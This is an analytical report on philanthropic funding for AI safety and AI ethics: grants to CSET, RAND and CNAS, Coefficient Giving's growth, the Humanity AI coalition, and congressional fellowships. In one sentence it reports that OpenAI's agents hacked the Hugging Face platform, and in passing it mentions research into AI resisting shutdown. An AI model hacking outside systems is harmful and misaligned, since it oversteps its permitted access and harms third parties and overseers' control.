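The largest of the early grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the national security community was too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can make an arms race worse. Open Philanthropy also expected that officials would soon face more demands to act on AI and would need good advice. One of the doubts it listed was that CSET might attract "premature regulatory attention" to AI.

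Much of the case for the grant rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the Biden White House, but Open Philanthropy continued its support, giving CSET $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August.

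Open Philanthropy reports giving $38.92 million in August 2021, but CSET announced an increase of $42 million. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, uses CSET's figure. A separate $3.33 million grant, which brings the sum to $42.25 million, probably explains the difference. Open Philanthropy made that grant from its biosecurity budget for a study of biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. With the earlier grants, the total is just over $105 million.

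Matheny later became head of the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger research institute that advises the US government, and Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny put into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists a later gift of $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists one of $2.5 million.

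RAND also received biosecurity money. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* put the amount at $10 million in May 2023. Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift, which may be the same gift after an increase.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, funded the work of its researcher Paul Scharre, who has since argued for licensing advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in late 2022 and $4 million in April 2023, a month before it released the one-sentence statement on extinction.

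### What a grant to a think tank buys

By August 2021, two and a half years after its launch, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The White House, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Congressional Research Service had all cited its work. Its director, Dewey Murdick, stressed that the funding let researchers choose important topics without having to deliver a specific project by a set date. Few think tanks have this freedom, since many depend on short contracts. So when a committee suddenly needs an expert on Chinese chip imports or AI-designed viruses, CSET may already have someone who has spent a year on the subject.

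One result was testimony at the Senate hearing on existential risk in September 2023, where the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott appeared alongside Murdick. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Private briefings can matter as much as hearings, and they leave fewer traces. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He claimed to have already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, contacts that would not appear in a list of hearings or registered lobbyists. Alstott stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that he made this request because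 the document was not yet final.

The grants also fund training programmes, including RAND's. Open Philanthropy provided the initial funding for the Horizon fellowship, which places staff in Congress and federal agencies. GovAI, an AI governance research centre that Open Philanthropy also funds, runs a fellowship whose applications grew more than a hundredfold in three years. Alumni have taken policy jobs in governments, AI companies and civil society, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*.

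Finally, a think tank gives people somewhere to work between government posts. Matheny went from an intelligence agency to CSET, then the White House, then RAND. CSET's founding team included former officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and by 2021 other staff had left for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. If a think tank hires them, political appointees who lose their jobs after an election can keep working on AI until their party returns to power.

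The tax rules on lobbying allow a foundation to pay for almost all of this, but the results in law have been modest. Berger called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing". California's governor vetoed a safety bill, the Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year, and an organised lobby against safety rules emerged, which Berger wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke by overstepping. Open Philanthropy's grants had by then given the AI safety field expertise and access in Washington, but not the majority needed to pass a bill.

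### How much of the money goes to policy?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building. The organisation gives no separate total for policy, and it is unclear how much policy work the figures include. The grants described in the post include a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended it, so at least some of the governance team's work seems to be included in the total.

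The other large grants in the post are for technical work. Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, was due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into the field. These grants and Epoch's renewal total over $300 million, none of which goes to a Washington think tank. The totals are therefore not evidence that AI safety advocates have six times as much to spend on influencing governments as they had in 2024.

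Technical grants can still bring influence over policy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of the two main organisations OpenAI called in to investigate after its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Legislators who want to understand that incident will want to hear from its investigators.

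Narrower counts for 2024 are much lower than $168 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a tally from October 2024, found only $28 million for technical safety, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The tally left out grants that its author classed as policy and any made later in the year. It also covered only grants listed under advanced AI, so it would have missed field-building grants filed under other headings. Berger explains that the public database it relied on generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. His own figure for technical research in 2024 was roughly $50 million. The remaining $118 million or so of the $168 million is more than the policy budget, because it also includes security and the training of technical researchers.

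The individual grants give a better idea of the minimum. Excluding biosecurity, the grants to CSET and RAND listed above total about $126 million from 2019 to 2025, or about $18 million a year. The true figure for policy must be higher, since this excludes CNAS, another grant to RAND in July 2024 and every smaller grant. Even this minimum would have made Open Philanthropy an important funder of technology policy in Washington, though the total is less than Resolution received in a single grant.

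The governance team's first open call for proposals, launched in 2024, shows what the team counts as policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists six areas: technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and the analysis of strategy and threats. A legal scholar could apply for money to study who is liable when an AI system causes a disaster, but someone studying biased welfare software would have had a harder time fitting their work into any of these areas.

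### The other funders

Several smaller funders also support AI safety, and a few are growing as fast as Coefficient Giving. Most of the amounts below are estimates based on the funders' announcements, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another's projects.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety money in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
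| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, founded in 2018 | Over $60 million | About $350 million, if the second half of the year matches the first |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn | About $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | About $30 million | About $100 million |

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wants firmer restrictions on AI than Open Philanthropy originally did. His priorities include certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. His fund also makes smaller AI safety grants, with a median of about $100,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy in the years to 2023. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of the proceeds from selling their companies, also supports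 work on global catastrophic risks.

The Future of Life Institute is both a funder and a campaigner. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research grants, some of which Open Philanthropy co-funded. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network. At the quoted price, the gift was nearly four times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024, though a recipient can rarely sell so much cryptocurrency at that price. The institute can therefore campaign for a pause or a ban without needing Coefficient Giving's approval.

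The FTX Future Fund shows the risk of relying on such donors. The fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return their grants.

Relying on Moskovitz and Tuna carries a milder version of the same risk. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appealed to new donors partly by arguing that they could build a more effective coalition and support work that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund.

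### Do the grantees follow their funder?

The think tanks say Open Philanthropy does not control their conclusions. RAND's spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's real-world harms as well as long-term risks. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said its AI policy grantees included many "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks".

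There is some evidence for these replies. Berger and Oehlsen point to two papers on whether AI language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers found in one that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND found in the other that current models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. It also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. CSET's early reports suggest that the institute was not preoccupied with extinction, since they covered military AI, robotics patents and methods of training AI on small amounts of data.

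But a funder can shape a debate without interfering in any reports, because it decides which institutes exist, who leads them and which subjects they have the money to study. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because he shared its outlook, then let him spend the money as he saw fit. An institute can honestly reach the conclusions its funder hoped for. CSET's work on security topics also shows that a grantee can disagree with its funder about extinction without doing anything for AI ethics.

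CSET's independence is harder to take for granted than RAND's. RAND does most of its work for the US government and could survive the loss of one foundation. Politico described CSET as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Its other donors include the Hewlett Foundation, which increased its support for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity to a total of $5 million over five years, as CSET announced, but that is about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. If Open Philanthropy lost interest, most of CSET's staff would need new jobs, and everyone there presumably knows it. (Moskovitz's early investment in the AI company Anthropic raises a different question, about conflicts of interest.)

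A more serious concern for AI ethics may be Coefficient Giving's stated views. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often consider proposed rules on "smaller-scale harms" overly restrictive, and that they are usually sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. But they praise proposals that would require the largest AI developers to adopt safety practices. The funder therefore often has an unfavourable view of the kind of rules that many AI ethics groups want.

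### The shortage of grantmakers

The field's grantmakers say they are short of staff, not money. In 2016, Karnofsky described senior staff time as scarcer than funding. Ten years and several billion dollars later, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main thing preventing it from doing more. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. In 2026, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could expect to direct over $30 million in their first year.

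Coefficient Giving has responded by making grants faster. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator, and Tsimerman's institute got its money 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. But its governance team closed its open call for proposals, partly to spend its time setting up new organisations instead of sorting through applications.

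Some people in the field are puzzled by the shortage of grantmaking staff. They reason that if several well-known safety groups could each make good use of another $10 million, one employee could grant $50 million in an afternoon. Grantmakers reply that some of these groups want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, others could use the money but not well enough to meet its standards, and others are waiting for someone to review their plans. More staff would shorten the wait for review, but the groups that don't meet the standards would still go unfunded because Coefficient Giving chooses where to set them.

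The imbalance may soon get worse. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even 5% would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

More grantmakers would not be enough, because the field also needs people to do the work. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. One example is policy advice and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected. In Washington, by contrast, Coefficient Giving has funded policy work since 2019.

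## Who pays for AI ethics work, and is the money interchangeable?

No single donor dominates AI ethics funding as Moskovitz and Tuna dominate AI safety funding. Much of the money comes from a dozen or so large American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Mozilla, Kapor and the Omidyar Network. Most came to AI through their existing grants to civil rights groups, journalists, worker organisations and democracy advocates, because these grantees kept encountering algorithms in their work.

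### From civil rights to algorithms

According to the Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table*, the foundation became concerned in 2010 that companies and public agencies were using unaccountable automated systems to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and criminal justice. Few civil society groups had the expertise to respond, and many of Ford's grantees saw a new threat to civil rights. Ford came to AI because automated decisions were hurting people its grantees already served, whereas Karnofsky had come to it by ranking possible causes.

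In February 2015 Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Mozilla and the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, formed a partnership called NetGain, according to Open Society Foundations' *Five major foundations announce groundbreaking plans*. The MacArthur Foundation's *$18M grants advance public interest technology* reports that NetGain's members committed $18 million to "public interest technology". Some of this money paid for fellowships that brought technologists into journalism, science and public policy, and some paid for work on how technology affects civil liberties, civil rights and consumers.

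A fund specifically for AI, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, followed in January 2017. GeekWire reported that it started with $27 million, including $10 million each from the Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* announced the first grants, to nine organisations, for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving cars. The fund was nearly three times as large as Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, so AI ethics was not obviously the poorer field then.

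Sears and Castleberry write in *Oversight to advance a people-centered future with AI* that when MacArthur adopted its first strategy for supporting the field in 2020, the people doing the work did not yet think of themselves as a field. Sears and Castleberry now see an "emerging, if fragile" ecosystem, and MacArthur's new five-year strategy concentrates on evaluating and auditing AI systems. Several of the American foundations have also joined European ones in the European AI & Society Fund, which since 2020 has supported groups that defend people's rights in EU technology policy.

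This history affects what the foundations pay for. A foundation that wants to reduce discrimination in general may fund a lawsuit, a workers' campaign or research with people harmed by a welfare algorithm. It also tends to support many groups, because discrimination takes many forms. In 2022 the Ford Foundation made 1,797 grants to 1,470 organisations across all its causes, according to its *Awarded grants*.

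Typical grants for AI ethics and AI safety are about the same size, but the largest safety grants are much bigger. Ford's median grant in 2022 was $250,000, while Open Philanthropy's median for AI safety in the years to 2023 was about $257,000. But Open Philanthropy launched CSET with $55 million, enough to hire dozens of people before looking for another funder. Ford's largest grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was $1.33 million over three years.

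Some organisations depend much less on what foundations think about AI. The ACLU, which campaigns against police use of facial recognition, gets much of its income from members and other individuals. They gave it about $24 million online in one weekend in January 2017, after President Trump restricted travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Those donors weren't choosing between algorithmic bias and human extinction, but they weren't giving specifically to technology work either, so that work has to compete with immigration, abortion and voting rights for money within the ACLU.

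### Two groups before and after spring 2023

The grant records of the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation give little sign that alarm about extinction quickly drew money away from the Algorithmic Justice League or the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). If the alarm had that effect on AI ethics, these two groups should have lost funding, because both rely on grants and their founders, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, are prominent critics of the alarm. Both foundations were still supporting DAIR in 2025, according to the Ford Foundation's *General Support* and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The annual figures below assume that each group spends its grant evenly over the grant period.

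| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | 2020 | $121,330 | 1 year | $121,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $500,000 | 2 years | $250,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | 3 years | $443,000 |
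| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | 2 years | $355,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 3 years | $333,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,100,000 | 2 years | $550,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | April 2025 | $1,250,000 | 21 months | $714,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $800,000 | 22 months | $436,000 |

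Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year in early 2023 to about $557,000 that summer, counting an older grant that was still running. Ford approved the increase in August, a few months after alarm about extinction spread that spring and two months before Buolamwini warned that such alarm was shifting resources. The Heising-Simons Foundation also gave the group $400,000 in 2023. The low starting point somewhat exaggerates the rise, because Ford had given roughly $210,000 in 2019. Unusually, Ford funded the five-year grant of 2021 with a bond it had issued to help nonprofits through the pandemic.

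Ford's grants to DAIR grew too, while MacArthur's were slightly smaller per year in 2025 than in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League's two older Ford grants ended in March and June 2026, leaving it with about $355,000 a year from Ford unless Ford has added another grant. That is over a third less than it received from Ford in 2024, though still three times the level of early 2023.

These records are evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which foundations cut their AI ethics grants once extinction became a popular concern. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which the grants grew less than they otherwise would have. ChatGPT made every kind of AI work more urgent, and Ford might have given even more without the alarm about extinction. The two groups are also unusually famous. A small organisation that studies tenant-screening software could have lost its funding in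 2023 without affecting these figures.

Tax filings, which normally show whether a group's total income has fallen, are of little help with the Algorithmic Justice League because it has operated through fiscal sponsors, established charities that accept and manage grants for projects without their own tax exemption. Ford paid its four grants in the table through four different organisations. A sponsor files one return for all its projects, so the league's income isn't reported separately. DAIR also began under a sponsor but by 2025 was receiving grants in its own name. Its own returns will make its finances easier to follow, but they provide no baseline from before spring 2023.

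### From $200 million to $500 million

On 1 November 2023, as Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would give more than $200 million to support AI in the public interest. The money was for protecting democracy and rights, empowering workers, making AI companies more accountable, developing international rules and using AI for public benefit. The ten were Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Mozilla, Kapor, Open Society, Packard, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund.

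It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new money. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla joins philanthropic coalition* (2023) presented it as a future investment. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* said the foundations were "collectively contributing" it, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances* said they "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". None of the three gave an end date. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun making grants. The pledge is therefore good evidence that the foundations remained committed to AI ethics after the open letters, but poor evidence that they had increased their budgets.

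Its timing also modestly supports agenda expansion. The foundations used a summit convened largely out of concern about extreme risks to publicise work on present harms. Michele Jawando of the Omidyar Network welcomed an effort to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms" in the network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*.

A larger coalition, Humanity AI, followed in October 2025. Its ten members committed $500 million over five years to democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of these areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

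Six of the ten had also made the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Mozilla, Kapor and Packard. The newcomers were the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations, which support the arts and humanities; the Lumina Foundation, which works on education; and the Siegel Family Endowment, which funds work on technology and society. Four other funders from the 2023 pledge, Open Society, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and Wallace, did not join at the launch. They may still fund AI ethics on their own, but the coalition moved towards culture and education.

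The MacArthur Foundation said at the launch that coalition members would make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, alongside a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, so the $500 million is not a single fund to which AI ethics groups can apply. The coalition has not published how much each member promised. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* describes its first aligned grants, which included $2 million each for the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, and $500,000 for Data & Society. AI Now's grant is for work on national security, a subject more familiar at CSET and RAND than at most AI ethics organisations.

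The pooled fund announced its first $18 million on 12 May 2026, a date given in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Of this, $8 million went to named recipients, whom the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists. Ten organisations received $500,000 each:

- AI Now, DAIR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice and TechEquity, which all work on harms from technology or on holding its makers to account;
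- the Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and civil society together;
- the Council on Foreign Relations, for analysis of AI policy;
- the Pulitzer Center, for training journalists;
- Student Defense, for guidance to colleges adopting AI;
- Kinfolk Tech, for art and technology about collective memory.

The other $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use and govern AI. AI ethics received $2.5 million of the $8 million if it is defined strictly, to cover only the first five organisations, and $6 million if the definition also includes AI Civics and the Partnership on AI.

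Humanity AI reserved the remaining $10 million for an open call, which it launched on 10 September 2026 with a deadline of 21 October. Applicants could request between $75,000 and $1 million, so the call could fund between ten and about 130 groups. Humanity AI had apparently not announced any winners by early December.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* favours organising over scholarship. It requires communities affected by AI to lead the projects and excludes projects that are primarily research. Its examples of suitable work include workers challenging surveillance by their employer and teachers writing AI rules for schools. Humanity AI (2026) limits eligibility to three of the coalition's five areas: education, labour and the economy, and the humanities and culture. A group that fights wrongful arrests from face recognition would fit better under democracy or security, the two excluded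 areas.

MacArthur's aligned grants and the amount announced by the pooled fund total $28 million, including $10 million still to be awarded. If the $500 million were spread evenly over five years, about $115 million would go out in the first 14 months. Other members have presumably made aligned grants too, and new programmes often start slowly, but the $500 million shouldn't be counted as money that AI ethics groups already have.

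### Does AI safety have ten times as much?

Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. AI safety has far more money, but the ten-to-one ratio is a poor measure of each side's ability to influence policy.

Much of Coefficient Giving's money pays for technical research. Its $160 million grant to Resolution for alignment research is larger than Humanity AI's average annual budget, but none of it pays for meetings with policymakers. Humanity AI also funds work that has little to do with AI ethics in the sense of preventing harm, such as art projects and support for creativity.

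The two figures also cover different periods. Coefficient Giving's is a forecast for one exceptional year and includes commitments that its grantees will spend over several years, such as Epoch AI's three-year renewal. Humanity AI's is an average over five years. With Coefficient Giving's 2025 total of $351 million, the ratio would be about 3.5 to one.

Suppose that 10% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and half of Humanity AI's $100 million pay for policy work. AI safety would then have $100 million a year for policy and AI ethics $50 million. If Coefficient Giving's share were 5%, the two would be equal. These percentages are guesses because neither organisation publishes the figures, and the true ratio could be well above or below two to one.

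Both totals also leave out other donors, and nobody has a complete count for either field. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving's staff, says that roughly $1 billion will come from Good Ventures alone, and that the staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. On the ethics side, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made $75.8 million of grants for "public purpose" AI in 2025, but these include work on climate, health and digital literacy.

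Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years, and no comparable increase is visible among the funders of AI ethics. AI ethics' share of funding has therefore probably fallen since 2023, though the amount it receives has probably risen. Whether the smaller share matters depends on where the AI safety money would otherwise have gone.

### Would the donors have funded the other side?

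Coefficient Giving's spending outside AI is the best guide to how it would otherwise spend its AI money. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and it is also increasing its support for global health and farm animal welfare. In July 2026 it committed $1 billion to GiveWell (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

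*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) notes that the $1 billion came on top of an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year, and that Coefficient Giving had halved the cost-effectiveness it required of a grant. So the rapid growth of AI safety has not obviously reduced funding even for the causes that share its budget. If Moskovitz and Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would more likely have paid for malaria prevention or saved the money than paid for audits of hiring software. Karnofsky ranked present harms lower in 2016, and Berger and Oehlsen were sceptical of many rules against such harms in 2025.

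This conclusion applies less well to other donors. Someone who has just become rich as an AI engineer, and who is worried about AI in general but has no settled view of its risks, might give to either community. If an adviser recommends AI safety, AI ethics could lose a donor it would otherwise have gained. Reid Hoffman's $10 million for the 2017 fund shows that technology fortunes can support AI ethics. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. These IPOs could make undecided donors much more important.

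The established funders of AI ethics show little inclination to switch to AI safety. No foundation is known to have closed a programme on algorithmic discrimination to pay for one on catastrophic risk. MacArthur's staff seem unlikely to do so. Sears and Castleberry treat talk of AI "threatening the future of humanity" as one of two extremes in company leaders' claims, the other being that AI will solve everything. The Omidyar Network seems more open to both agendas, and RAND's Jeff Alstott sent people there his proposal for licensing advanced AI. But the network has joined both coalitions for AI in the public interest, and receiving Alstott's proposal does not mean it funded it.

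Some organisations receive money from both networks. CSET's funders include Open Philanthropy and the Hewlett Foundation, which contributed to the 2017 ethics fund. The networks' interests also overlap in evaluation. MacArthur wants independent audits of AI systems, and Coefficient Giving has paid for tests of what advanced models can do, so a laboratory that can do both could reasonably apply to both funders.

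The same is true of journalism. Humanity AI supports the Pulitzer Center's training for reporters. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend that amount on coverage of AI. A newspaper could use either grant to hire a reporter who writes about both subjects. Money is closest to interchangeable in work like this, where one grant can serve both agendas. It is much less interchangeable for a lawsuit over welfare benefits or a study of whether an AI system might resist being shut down.

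Philanthropy that promotes the use of AI may compete with AI ethics for funding more than AI safety does. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders announced $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring how AI can help the people they serve. A foundation concerned about poverty could easily have to choose between funding AI tools for caseworkers and funding people who challenge bad ones, but few such foundations would ever have considered funding work on superintelligence instead.

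AI safety funding could still harm AI ethics groups without taking any of their donors. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to raise salaries to compete for top talent. If this raises pay for people who can test machine-learning models, a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI will buy less of their time. The effect should be strongest for technical auditors and close to zero for employment lawyers and community organisers. Grant databases cannot measure this competition, because the AI ethics group's income stays the same.

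### Other reasons for losing money

Some funding losses since 2023 have nothing to do with AI safety. Open Society announced in July 2023 that it would cut at least 40% of its staff as part of a reorganisation across all its causes, and later told staff it would end much of its work inside the European Union. If a European digital rights group lost its Open Society grant in 2024, the reorganisation would explain the loss much better than the growth in AI safety funding at the time.

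Political pressure on American nonprofits increased after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump has called for criminal charges against George Soros, Open Society's founder. The National Science Foundation also cancelled many research grants in 2025, including grants for work on misinformation and on diversity in science. Researchers who lose federal money turn to private foundations, so an AI ethics group may compete with more applicants for the same grant even if the foundation's budget has not changed. Foundations that support civil rights also face urgent new demands from immigrants' groups and legal defence funds.

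Comparing AI ethics groups with similar organisations that do no work on AI can help separate these causes. If a funder cuts grants for voting rights and AI ethics by the same proportion, concern about catastrophic AI risk is an unlikely reason. If it maintains voting rights grants, cuts AI ethics grants and starts funding AI safety, crowding out is much more plausible. The timing of losses also helps, since federal cuts in 2025 cannot explain a loss in 2023.

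Grant renewals will soon provide more evidence. DAIR's 2025 Ford grant ran only until September 2026, and the Algorithmic Justice League's largest Ford grant ended in June 2026. Humanity AI's $500,000 for DAIR would replace about eight months of DAIR's former Ford funding. The Algorithmic Justice League was not among the coalition's first recipients.

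## Who places staff and advisers in government?

Outside funders also pay for fellowships that place people in government, usually for a year or two in a congressional office or a federal agency. The most criticized of these fellowships, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, began with money from Open Philanthropy. A fellow can have more influence than a think tank report, because the fellow may decide which reports a senator reads.

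### Why offices take fellows

Congress has very few technical staff. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such person. In other offices, whoever handles AI also handles several other subjects. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, says staff who come to him for help tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

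Congress had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which was created in 1972 and produced some 750 reports before Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, started a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the team "better than nothing". He points out that Congress could fund as much expertise as it liked, but seems not to want more.

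Fellows enter agencies and Congress under different rules. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits, and GAO describes it as a way to fill gaps in critical skills. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, an assignment can last up to two years, and a nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing advice, research or education to governments or universities. The outside employer often pays the salary. Politico has described the Act as covering Capitol Hill too, but the House also has its own guidelines. The House Ethics Committee allows members to accept a fellow from a mid-career education programme while the fellow's employer continues to pay them.

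The two sets of rules are nearly opposite on whether an assignment may benefit the sponsor. The US Geological Survey's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance* calls for assignments that benefit both the agency and the outside organisation. The House ethics manual bars fellows from projects that benefit their sponsor even indirectly, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO added that the House rule was hard to enforce because the House, unlike the Senate, did not require disclosure of a fellow's pay.

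### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who helped launch CSET. He recounted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that, while recruiting at CSET in 2019, he found that people who understood AI rarely had policy experience, so it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, took applications in 2021, and set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows. Zwetsloot's team ran the programme as consultants until Horizon could operate as a separate nonprofit.

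Applicants choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Open Philanthropy asked the first applicants for a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation. It wanted expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, and did not expect most fellows to have worked in policy. Horizon now assesses applicants with written questions, interviews and paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

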